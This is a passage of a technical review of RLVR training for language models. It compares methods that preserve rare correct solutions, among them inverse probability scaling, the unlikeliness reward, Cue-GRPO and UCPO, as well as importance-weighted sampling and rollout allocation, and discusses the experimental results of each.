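Pass@k can't show which answers gain or lose probability, so some studies measure each answer separately. Lin and colleagues looked at 121 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong but the right answer appeared in at least one of 32 samples. After training, accuracy on these problems rose by 49.9 percentage points, and the share of the originally most common wrong answer fell from 28% to 11%. Accuracy would have fallen if training simply made common answers more common.

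A comparison run trained the same model to reproduce the original model's most common answer, whether or not it was correct. After 100 steps, pass@1 was still 16.9 points above the original model's, because the most common answer was often right, but pass@32 was 4.9 points below. Training with real rewards raised pass@32 by 7.4 points. The reward therefore determines whether an answer gains or loses probability, as the theory predicts.

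In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of measurement in chess, where they could list every legal move. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to reason in sequences of moves, and used GRPO to train them on puzzles. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 0.05, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

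The second pattern, which the paper calls "tail discovery", needn't make a puzzle newly solvable, because a move with a probability just under 0.05 already turns up in 56% of sets of 16 samples. Each position has only one accepted move, so correct moves can't compete with one another. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each move, the most probable wrong move would always lose probability. When training strengthens a wrong favourite, sampling noise or updates on other puzzles must therefore be responsible, much as in the mazes with one solution.

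### Fewer ways of being right

Pass@k also can't detect a model that keeps solving a problem but always in the same way. To measure this, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench, a set of tasks with several solutions, such as graph colouring, algebra and Python programming. An automatic checker decides both whether a response is correct and which solution, or mode, it contains. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use mode c, their diversity measure is

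$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses use different modes.

In the earlier example, correct responses A and B started with probabilities 0.20 and 0.02, which gives a PCMD of 0.165. By time 10, their probabilities were 0.884 and 0.017, and PCMD had fallen to 0.037. The success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.90 over the same period, so pass@k improved for every k.

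d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on five kinds of task, using five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. It must therefore have fallen on at least four of the five tasks under MaxRL, which fits the earlier conclusion that giving hard prompts more weight doesn't protect rare solutions to any one prompt. On the Python tasks, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

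Larger models' answers can be even more concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On the Python tasks, even 512 attempts produced only one to four different solutions out of several hundred. There is no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, so these figures cannot establish why its answers are so concentrated.

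A fall in PCMD doesn't prove frequency weighting either, since sampling noise can determine which mode becomes dominant. To show that frequency matters, researchers would need to check whether the modes that become dominant are usually the ones that were most frequent at the start.

### Three explanations for a fall in pass@k

When pass@k falls at large k, at least three things may have happened:

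- Common correct responses may have displaced rare ones to the same prompt. This frequency weighting doesn't lower the success rate on that prompt, but it can hurt on new prompts where only the rare method works.
- The model may have lost coverage of particular hard prompts, for example because updates on easier prompts interfered with them.
- The policy may have become less diverse in general, so that it repeats its right and wrong answers more often, much as it would at a lower sampling temperature.

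The average pass@k curve can't distinguish a model that lost 5 problems out of 100 from one that lost 15 and gained 10, because the score falls by five points in both cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many problems the original model solved that the trained model no longer solves.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
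| Problems gained and lost | Lost coverage of particular prompts | The cause of the losses |
| Diversity among correct responses | Loss of alternative solutions | Whether frequency or chance picked the winners |
| Change in probability by initial frequency | A bias towards common correct responses | Whether pass@k falls as a result |
| Pass@k on tasks with one solution | Losses without competing correct responses | Whether such competition adds to the loss elsewhere |
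| Pass@k at a higher temperature | Whether general concentration explains the loss | Which responses lost probability |

Counts of gained and lost problems need a correction for chance, such as a second set of samples from the original model or Yang's subtraction of reverse cases. The temperature test raises the trained model's temperature until its responses are as varied as the original's. If pass@k then recovers, general concentration is enough to explain the loss. Average token entropy alone is a poor guide to concentration. When Lin and colleagues rewarded the most common answer, pass@32 fell below the original model's while entropy hardly changed, because the model settled on an answer at a few tokens among thousands.

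He and colleagues' uplift rates are the most direct evidence of frequency weighting, and ModeBench provides the clearest evidence that alternatives disappear. Neither varies a solution's initial frequency while holding everything else constant. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies the starting distribution in small tasks where it can measure probabilities exactly, and finds strong effects on the outcome of training. To test frequency weighting without confounding a proof's rarity with its length, one could apply that method to a prompt with two equally correct solutions and swap which one starts out common.

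## Reweighting correct responses by their rarity

MaxRL and the focal weight don't change the balance among correct responses to a prompt. Several recent methods shift it by giving rarer correct responses more credit. They differ mainly in how they determine rarity.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling (IPS). It replaces the reward of an outcome o with

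$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)},$$

where p(o) is the total probability of all responses that lead to that outcome. An outcome is whatever the reward depends on, such as a finished molecule. Training treats the divisor as a fixed number. Otherwise the probabilities would cancel, and the average scaled reward would be a constant with a gradient of zero.

With one logit per outcome, each logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its scaled advantage. The average scaled reward is $\sum_k p_k(r_k/p_k)$, which is simply R, the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. Therefore

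$$\dot z_i = p_i\Big(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\Big) = r_i - p_iR.$$

Training stops when every outcome has probability $r_i/R$, and Sinha and colleagues prove that training with exact gradients converges to this distribution. When rewards are 0 or 1, all correct outcomes end up equally probable and the probability of wrong ones goes to zero. The right-hand side is R times the gradient that supervised learning would follow on examples drawn in proportion to their reward. Exact IPS with these rewards therefore behaves like supervised training on a dataset in which each correct answer appears equally often.

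In the earlier example, correct responses A and B have probabilities 0.20 and 0.02, and a wrong response has 0.78. R is 2, so under IPS A's logit rises at a rate of 0.60 and B's at 0.96. IPS therefore closes the gap between A and B, whereas the natural policy gradient would keep A ten times as common as B.

### What a group can estimate

Nobody can compute p(o) for a language model, so the practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates it as the outcome's share of the group. It also sets a floor ε on the estimate to limit the largest weights. Suppose a group of eight contains three samples of A, one of B and four wrong responses. Each sample of A then has a scaled reward of 8/3 and the sample of B has 8, so each outcome's rewards total 8 before GRPO subtracts the mean.

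This equality holds only among outcomes that appear in the group. Averaged over many groups of N samples, an outcome with probability p contributes its reward multiplied by its chance of appearing at least once, $1-(1-p)^N$. When p is far below 1/N, this chance is about Np, so the contribution is again roughly proportional to p. For example, if two correct outcomes have probabilities 0.002 and 0.0002, the first receives 9.9 times as much scaled reward as the second in groups of eight, compared with 10 times as much without the correction.

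Even B, at a probability of 0.02, loses most of the benefit. The table shows the expected logit rates, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

| Logit | Ordinary gradient | Exact IPS | IPS with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.156 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

With groups of eight, A's logit rises more than five times as fast as B's, so the gap between them still widens at first. If A later reaches 0.80 while B is still at 0.02, the gap narrows, because B's logit then rises at about 0.109 and A's at 0.094.

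IPS-GRPO can also update the model when every response in a group is correct. If seven of the eight responses are A and one is B, plain GRPO makes no update, but the scaled rewards are 8/7 for A and 8 for B, so B's logit rises and A's falls. The method can restore balance between correct responses on prompts that the model has already solved.

However, if all the correct responses in a group are different outcomes, they all have the same estimated frequency. GRPO's normalisation then removes the scaling, and the method is identical to plain GRPO. This would happen in nearly every group if the outcome were the full text of a long proof, so IPS-GRPO needs a coarser definition of an outcome.

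### Grids, hypotheses and molecules

Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on grids where each cell has a known reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good peaks, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. The distance between the learned distribution and the reward-proportional one was 0.003 with IPS-GRPO and 0.028 with GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO and 0.00052 for GRPO.

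Another grid had two outcomes with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training but ended up reaching the one with more paths nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often, although it still converged on a few paths to each.

The language model experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid answer to each problem. One task asks for causal graphs that fit a set of observations, another for block structures that match a view from above, and a third for Boolean expressions that fit partial data. The recovery rate is the fraction of valid answers that appear among the model's samples. With Gemma-3 4B, averaged over five seeds, the results were:

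| Method | Causal graphs (%) | Block structures (%) | Boolean expressions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large differences, but the comparison has no figures for the model before training, so it doesn't show whether training preserved existing answers or discovered new ones. The size of the effect also depends on the settings. On causal graphs, recovery was only 17.6% with groups of four, and the best of fifteen combinations of group size and floor reached 43.9%. With a floor of 0.2, recovery was 42.0%, 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2% for groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64. Sinha and colleagues describe a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates, but that doesn't explain the drop at 32. In *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three other models trained with IPS-GRPO had recovery rates between 27% and 55% on block structures.

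In drug discovery, IPS-GRPO replaced the learning rule of REINVENT, an established method for training models that generate molecules. Limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, it found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with REINVENT's 5,695. Above 0.85, it found 1,580 compared with 418. On a second task that restricted how the molecules could be synthesised, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found 1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling, because it didn't include plain GRPO and the scaling has no effect on a batch of 64 unless some molecules repeat.

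### A bonus for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues avoid having to define an outcome. Their unlikeliness reward ranks the responses in a group by the probability of the full text, from 0 for the most probable to N − 1 for the least, and gives each correct proof the reward

$$r_i = 1-\beta\,\frac{N-\text{rank}_i}{N}.$$

Wrong proofs still get a reward of 0. With β = 0.25 and groups of 32, the reward for a correct proof ranges from 0.75 for the most probable text to 0.99 for the least probable.

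The effect on the advantage is larger when the model usually succeeds. If half the responses are correct and spread evenly over the ranks, the least probable correct proof has about 1.8 times the advantage of the most probable. If 30 of 32 are correct, the mean reward is about 0.82 and the most probable correct proofs have a negative advantage. Once the success rate passes about 86%, correctness no longer determines the direction of each update, although He et al. say that it does.

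They also tried making two or three optimisation passes over each batch, which can shift the later updates towards rarer proofs because of clipping. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each model solved in 32 attempts during a single run through the data:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 8,006 |
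| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The best variant solved 358 more problems than the untrained model, more than twice GRPO's gain of 153. Since the model attempted each problem before training on it, the gains reflect what it had learned from other problems. Part of the difference could come from the KL penalty, which was five times stronger in every variant except plain GRPO. However, a control run with only that change hardly raised pass@k above the untrained model's at large k.

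The combined variant reversed the rank bias, making rare correct proofs more likely to gain probability than common ones. Extra passes alone left the bias in place but raised the probability of more proofs at every rank. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2 but substantially improved pass@k at large k. It adds almost no computation, whereas a second pass makes each training step about 37% longer. Four passes made training unstable.

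In a final run on 11,000 theorems, the combined variant performed about as well as DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover. On the 200 held-out theorems, its pass@32 was 84.3%, compared with 84.8% for DeepSeek's prover, and its pass@128 was 88.8%, compared with 87.5%. The differences are close to the margin of error.

### When are two responses the same?

The probability of a full text usually falls as the text gets longer, so the unlikeliness reward partly favours long proofs. Park and colleagues' method, ReCo, instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and divides each response's contribution by this mean times the number of responses in the group. The correction is mild. In a group of eight, a response with a mean of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.14, and one with a mean of 0.6 gets 0.21.

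ReCo applies the weight to wrong responses too, so it also increases the penalty on unusual failures. Those penalties can push probability back towards common tokens. A second correction addresses this kind of concentration by changing the token-level probability ratio from $p/p_{\text{old}}$ to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}.$$

If a token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its ratio is 1.06 in GRPO and 0.53 in ReCo, so the token has less influence on later updates from the same batch under ReCo.

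Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, group correct solutions by the methods they appear to use. Their method, Cue-GRPO, searches each solution for 27 cues, such as modular arithmetic, substitution or splitting into cases, and clusters solutions with similar cue counts. It multiplies the advantage of each solution in a cluster of size n by a factor proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the cluster's total credit is proportional to $n^{1-\alpha}$. In plain GRPO, where α = 0, a cluster of four has four times the credit of a single solution. With their preferred value of α = 0.8, it would have 1.3 times as much.

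In practice the correction was weaker, because Cue-GRPO limits the weights and ignores some clusters that contain only one solution. Credit grew with cluster size to the power 0.72, instead of the intended 0.2. If the smallest factor is below 1.05, the method then raises all the factors until the smallest reaches 1.05. Common solutions therefore keep at least as much credit as under GRPO, and the total credit for correct solutions increases.

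Lochab and colleagues start from an objective with a definite target. They have shown that expected return is indifferent between policies that are always correct, so their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a preference among them:

$$L = \log p - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

Here p is the success rate, q is the policy's distribution over correct responses and u is the uniform distribution over them. For any positive τ, the only optimum is a policy that is always correct and gives every correct response the same probability.

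The gradient gives each correct response a weight of $(1-\tau)q+\tau u$, a mixture of its current share and an equal share. With one logit per response and exact gradients, this leads to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (1-\tau-p)(q_A-q_B).$$

The gap between A and B therefore widens until the success rate exceeds 1 − τ, then begins to close. Lochab and colleagues used τ = 0.2, which puts the turning point at 80%, a success rate the policy may never reach on hard prompts.

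A uniform distribution over correct texts is also a questionable target when the texts are long. There are far more long correct proofs than short ones, because each optional remark multiplies the number of variants. A uniform policy would therefore almost always write long proofs, and it wouldn't balance the underlying strategies.

UCPO estimates rarity by comparing each correct response's probability with those of the other correct responses in the group. If two 500-token responses differ by only 0.05 in average log-probability per token, one is $e^{25}$ times as probable as the other. If the calculation uses the probabilities of whole responses, as the formula specifies, nearly all of the equal-share term goes to the least probable response. With four correct responses and τ = 0.2, UCPO multiplies that response's advantage by 1.6 and the other three advantages by 0.8.

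| Method | What counts as the same | Estimate of rarity | Responses reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | Same outcome under a task-specific rule | Share of the group | Rewarded |
| Unlikeliness reward | Same text | Rank by text probability | Correct |
| ReCo | Same text | Geometric mean of token probabilities | All |
| Cue-GRPO | Similar cues | Cluster size in the group | Correct |
| UCPO | Same text | Text probability relative to other correct samples | Correct |

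Counting outcomes or clusters can treat two differently worded responses as the same method, but the counts are coarse in small groups. Text probabilities distinguish every response, but an unusual phrasing of the standard proof may look rarer than a proof that uses a different method.

### How much of the gain comes from rarity?

All three methods raised pass@k at large k, but their comparisons suggest that other changes account for part of the gain. Lochab and colleagues trained three models with groups of eight and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. They also included F-GRPO, which reweights only whole prompts:

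| Model | GRPO pass@1 (%) | UCPO pass@1 (%) | GRPO pass@64 (%) | F-GRPO pass@64 (%) | UCPO pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

F-GRPO achieved between 41% and 74% of UCPO's gain in pass@64. On the second model, a method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage reached 83.1%, almost the same as UCPO. UCPO's correct solutions to the same problem also shared fewer equations than GRPO's. On average, 21.5% of the expressions in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution, compared with 18.2% under GRPO.

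ReCo raised average pass@64 from 65.8% to 68.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 69.0% to 72.6% on the 7B version. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 57.5%, above GRPO's 46.2% but below the original model's 59.7%. On the 1.5B model, the response weight alone gave 68.1% and the token correction alone gave 67.7%.

ReCo also kept the openings of solutions more varied. Late in training, 95% of solutions sampled from the 7B model began differently, compared with 66% under GRPO. But in the 1.5B model, where Park and colleagues tracked training rewards, rewards rose more slowly under ReCo than under GRPO. Some of ReCo's diversity may therefore come from changing the policy less. The experiments didn't test this by running GRPO with a lower learning rate.

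Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems with groups of 64 responses. On 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Cue-GRPO raised pass@1 by 1.0 percentage point over GRPO and pass@256 by 4.4 points. Within 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed. Cue-GRPO's average pass@k for k up to 256 was higher than GRPO's in all three training seeds, by 0.6 to 2.9 points.

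The most informative control assigned correct solutions to clusters at random. Averaged over k up to 128, performance was 32.6% with GRPO, 34.1% with random clusters and 36.2% with cue-based clusters, so random clusters produced about 40% of the gain. The remaining 2.1 points are uncertain because Cue-GRPO's results on this measure varied by 3.1 points between seeds.

Using a language model to form the clusters didn't help on AIME. A version of an earlier judge-based method, UARL, scored below plain GRPO there and increased training time by 62%, compared with 6% for the cues. But on a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judge-based clusters gave the best results. The 27 cues came from competition mathematics, so they may suit AIME better than other subjects.

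### A different objective, with more noise

Dividing by small probabilities makes the learning signal noisier. In the example with A at 0.20 and B at 0.02, the ordinary reward has a standard deviation of 0.41. The scaled reward is 5 for A and 50 for B, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 7.1. Estimating frequency from a group of eight responses caps the scaled reward at 8, but the cap brings back much of the frequency weighting.

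IPS can temporarily lower the success rate. Suppose A has probability 0.80, B has 0.02 and the wrong response has 0.18. A's scaled reward of 1.25 is below the average of 2, so its logit falls. With exact gradients, A loses probability at a rate of 0.060, and B and the wrong response each gain about half of that loss. The wrong response eventually disappears, but stopping training early could leave the model less accurate.

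A more lasting problem arises when rewards can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose one outcome earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.1 each. The rewards total 101, so a reward-proportional policy chooses the best outcome only about 1% of the time. Its expected return is about 0.11, whereas a policy that maximised expected return would earn 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can preserve low-quality outcomes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. With strict 0/1 rewards, mediocre outcomes earn nothing, and the only remaining concern is whether the checker is right.

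### Underweighting as protection

Checkers can wrongly accept a response, as when a unit test passes a faulty program or a comparison of final answers passes a lucky guess. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an error has little effect on the ordinary policy gradient when the response is improbable under the initial policy.

They compare two training runs that start from the same policy and have the same rewards except on a set of improbable responses. For a fixed training time T, the two policies remain within any chosen distance ε of each other if the set's initial probability is below

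$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where Δ is the largest reward error and B is the size of the largest feature vector used to compute the logits. The result assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, so it doesn't depend on failing to sample the bad response. The response contributes little because the softmax multiplies its update by its own probability. The protection is temporary, since the required initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

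Suppose the only correct response has probability 0.20, and the checker also accepts a faulty response with probability 0.001. The ordinary gradient raises the correct response's logit at a rate of 0.16 and the faulty one's at 0.0008. Exact IPS raises them at 0.60 and 0.998, and training ends with both at probability 0.5. If the checker instead accepts two correct outcomes and three faulty ones, exact IPS ends with a true success rate of 40%, however rare the faulty outcomes were at the start. UCPO's optimum has the same weakness, because it is uniform over everything the checker accepts.

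Practical versions amplify errors less. With groups of eight, IPS-GRPO increases the faulty response's average contribution about eightfold. The unlikeliness reward gives the rarest accepted response at most a third more reward than the most common one. He and colleagues also used Lean, which rejects faulty proofs. The risk is greater when the reward depends only on a final answer, where a solution may be rare because its reasoning is wrong.

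Plain policy gradients give rare responses little weight, which protects against rare errors but also makes them neglect rare successes. In the corner trap, for example, a common but mediocre response delays learning a better one. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Mistakenly giving the mediocre response a low reward can then speed up learning. They also find that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training when the model writes them much more often than fully correct ones.

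### When frequency is also the test of correctness

Some test-time reinforcement learning methods train a model on unlabelled problems without a checker by treating the model's most common answer as correct. They therefore treat a rare answer as probably wrong, while a rarity bonus would treat it as especially valuable. Zhang and colleagues call this the frequency conflict.

The experiments used HypoSpace, where most problems have several valid answers. With Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding the most common causal graph gave an accuracy of 99.97% but recovered only 36.9% of the valid graphs. Accepting the two most common answers reduced both accuracy and recovery to 19%, because the second most common answer was often wrong.

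Their method, MS-TTRL, has the model check each distinct answer eight times by working backwards from it to the conditions of the problem. Answers that pass at least seven checks count as correct, those that pass four or fewer count as wrong, and the rest receive their pass rate as a reward. Only answers in the first category receive a bonus for rarity. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that also scaled the rewards of uncertain answers:

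| Training on causal graphs | Accuracy (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer counts as correct | 99.97 | 36.9 |
| Self-checking, rarity bonus for all rewarded answers | 59.6 | 49.5 |
| Self-checking, rarity bonus for confirmed answers only | 93.8 | 45.9 |

Restricting the bonus to confirmed answers raised accuracy by 34 percentage points and lowered recovery by less than four. Even with this restriction, recovery on block structures was 28.4% with a mild bonus and 10.4% without one.

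The results depend on how well the model can check its own answers. On MACE-Math, a set of number problems with several valid answers, MS-TTRL recovered 44.3%, compared with 34.4% for the majority method and 68.2% for IPS-GRPO with true labels. MS-TTRL recovered less than the original model, so training still lost valid answers that the model could produce before.

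## Changing which responses are sampled

Rarity weights can rebalance credit only among the correct responses in a group. Another approach is to sample from a distribution μ that produces rare responses more often than the policy π does. If training corrects for this by multiplying each response's contribution by the full importance weight π(y)/μ(y), the expected update is exactly the on-policy one and still favours frequent responses. To change the balance, training has to weaken the correction or leave it out.

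### What a full correction leaves unchanged

In the earlier example, the policy gives correct response A a probability of 0.20, correct response B 0.02, and a wrong response 0.78. Suppose a sampler draws A and B with probability 0.10 each and the wrong response with probability 0.80. The importance weight is 2 for A and 0.2 for B, so the sampler draws B five times as often as the policy would, but each draw counts one-fifth as much.

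| | Policy's own samples | New sampler, full weights | New sampler, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected logit rate of A | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.080 |
| Expected logit rate of B | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.080 |
| Standard deviation per draw, A | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation per draw, B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a group of eight misses B | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

(The last column uses the sampler's own average reward, 0.20, as the baseline.)

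With full weights, B's logit becomes less noisy and A's noisier, and the chance of missing B falls by half, but A's logit still rises ten times as fast as B's. Without weights, both logits rise at the same rate. Capping the weights at 1 gives a result between these two, with A's logit rising at a rate of 0.094 and B's at 0.017.

### Scale, direction and variance

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse samplers that produce more successes than the policy would, for example because the model sees a hint. Without importance weights, training acts as if the reward of response y were

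$$R'(y) = \frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,R(y).$$

In one example, two correct responses have probabilities 0.01 and 0.04 under the policy, and 0.10 and 0.02 under the sampler. Using the sampler raises the success rate from 5% to 12%. The checker gives both responses a reward of 1, but their effective rewards become 10 and 0.5.

Let g be the on-policy gradient, û the uncorrected estimate and u its average. The mean squared error splits into three parts:

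$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat u-g\|^2 = (\alpha-1)^2\|g\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat u-u\|^2.$$

Here αg is the component of u along g, and r is the component perpendicular to g. The terms measure errors in scale and direction, and sampling variance. For the unweighted sampler in the table, α is 0.76 and u points about 25 degrees away from g. Only the change in direction helps B relative to A, because rescaling the whole gradient would leave the ratio of their logit rates at ten to one.

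The factor α matters if there is a KL penalty, because uncorrected sampling multiplies the reward's gradient by α but not the penalty's. The penalty therefore becomes relatively weaker when α is above 1. In a simulation of this case with exact gradients, the intended objective peaked after about 70 steps and then fell, while the objective that training actually optimized kept rising.

Changing the direction of the gradient can help or hurt training. In another simulation, the sampler favoured responses worth 0.5 over responses worth 1, which gave the worse responses an effective reward of 2.15 and the better ones 0.46. Without a correction for this sampling, training got stuck at an average reward of 0.5, while the ordinary policy gradient eventually found the better responses.

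Full correction avoids this error but can add a lot of variance. Kim and Barke show this with a policy that produced the best responses about 60% of the time and a sampler that produced them with probability 0.00003. Most groups contained no such response, and when one did appear, its weight was about 20,000. With groups of 16, over 80% of 256 corrected runs ended with an average reward below 0.9, and with groups of 256, 5.5% did. Every on-policy run succeeded, although on-policy and corrected runs had the same expected update.

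### Exploding weights

Long responses make the problem worse, because a response's weight is the product of its token ratios. If the policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 5% higher than the sampler does, the weight is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion. The training framework verl limits the logarithm of the weight to 20 to avoid numerical problems, and Kim and Barke often hit that limit in preliminary runs.

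The proposed remedy is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which generates all the responses in a group in parallel and keeps a running weight for each. When the weights become too unequal, it resamples the partial responses in proportion to their weights and resets every weight to the mean. If four partial responses have weights of 3, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, the new set contains three copies of the first on average, and each member has weight 1. Under certain stability assumptions, the variance grows additively with length instead of multiplicatively. However, the copies share a beginning, so the group has fewer distinct responses. Resampling also moves the group back towards what the policy would have written.

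Kim and Barke tested both versions on Qwen3-1.7B, using 500 mathematics problems that the model initially solved about 2% of the time. The enriched samples came from a model given hints. Unenriched GRPO was ahead until about step 250 of 500, then fell behind. Its final pass@k was lower than the original model's, while both enriched runs finished higher than the original.

The corrected run's result is surprising, because full correction should reproduce the on-policy update on average. Kim and Barke attribute the result to the exposure to hinted successes. Another possible reason is that some bias remained, since the SMC guarantee applies to REINFORCE but does not carry over to GRPO's normalisation. The corrected run's advantage was statistically significant in pass@k but not in pass@1. The comparison matched training steps but did not account for the compute used for hinted generation.

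### Larger groups

Larger groups need no correction because the responses still come from the policy. They reduce noise in the gradient estimate and the chance of missing a rare success, but the exact gradient still weights responses by their frequency.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for sampling hundreds of responses per group. It splits the change in the success rate after one update into a part due to sampled options, which is never negative, and a part due to unsampled options, which can be negative. The second part depends on sums of the unsampled options' squared probabilities, with an expected value of $\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^N$, so it shrinks as the group size N grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options, every one gained probability when the groups were very large.

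That result depends on nearly all the correct options starting out equally likely. If A has probability 0.80 and B has 0.02, B loses probability even under exact gradients, so no group size can prevent this.

The language model test continued training a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. All runs used 64 H100 GPUs:

| Further training | Responses (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
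|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Groups of 16 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Groups of 512 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| Groups of 512 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Large groups used the hardware more efficiently, nearly doubling the responses generated per second. The share of responses usable for training rose from 41% to 62%, because fewer groups were entirely right or entirely wrong. Accuracy improved only slightly, though, and the runs with large groups also had a higher learning rate and fewer prompts per step. The comparison measured success on a single attempt, so it can't show whether the model still produced rare correct solutions.

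The focal weight of Plyusov and colleagues gives easy prompts less weight. With groups of eight responses, it reached about the same pass@256 as plain GRPO with groups of 32, both in mathematics and on other benchmarks.

### More samples for uncertain prompts

Training can move samples from prompts that already give a signal to prompts that don't, instead of enlarging every group. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28% of the problems in a mathematics training set.

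AdaRoll-GRPO, a method from Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, chooses which prompt gets each new response. It tracks each prompt's attempts and successes, keeps an estimate of its success rate, and follows a rule computed before training, so it adds no optimisation during training. In their illustration, four prompts share 16 responses. Two prompts give mixed results after two responses each, which leaves five and seven for the other two. The total number of responses is the same as in GRPO. They report consistent improvements over GRPO across several datasets and models.

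Other methods reallocate samples by difficulty or in stages. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate group size for each difficulty level while holding the average fixed. *XRPO* (2025) spreads half of its budget evenly across prompts, then gives the rest to those where more samples should reduce uncertainty most. If a prompt has produced no successes, XRPO also shows the model verified solutions to related problems, which changes the sampling distribution as well as the number of samples.

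When only the number of samples changes, responses still come from the policy, so A still appears ten times as often as B among the correct ones. Extra samples help B by reducing the chance that it isn't sampled at all. Choosing the number of samples based on rewards already observed can also distort the baseline. If sampling stopped at the first success on a prompt with a 10% success rate, the group's mean reward would average about 0.26 rather than 0.10.

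### Starting from the middle of a solution

A prompt that the model almost never solves may become manageable after a few correct steps. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore ask which intermediate states to sample from. If the gradient of the log-probability has about the same typical size everywhere, variance is lowest when the chance of starting from state s is proportional to

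$$d^\pi(s)\,\sigma_\pi(s),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy reaches the state and $\sigma_\pi(s)$ is the standard deviation of the reward from there. Dividing by the change in sampling frequency would keep the estimator unbiased.

The practical method, VSR, omits that correction. It stores the beginnings of recent successful responses, samples them according to a rough estimate of their uncertainty, and generates a new group of continuations from each. The loss is computed only on the continuations.

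This can teach the model to finish a rare solution without making it more likely to start one. The buffer is also skewed towards methods the policy already uses often, because they contribute more stored beginnings and the uncertainty estimate doesn't distinguish between methods.

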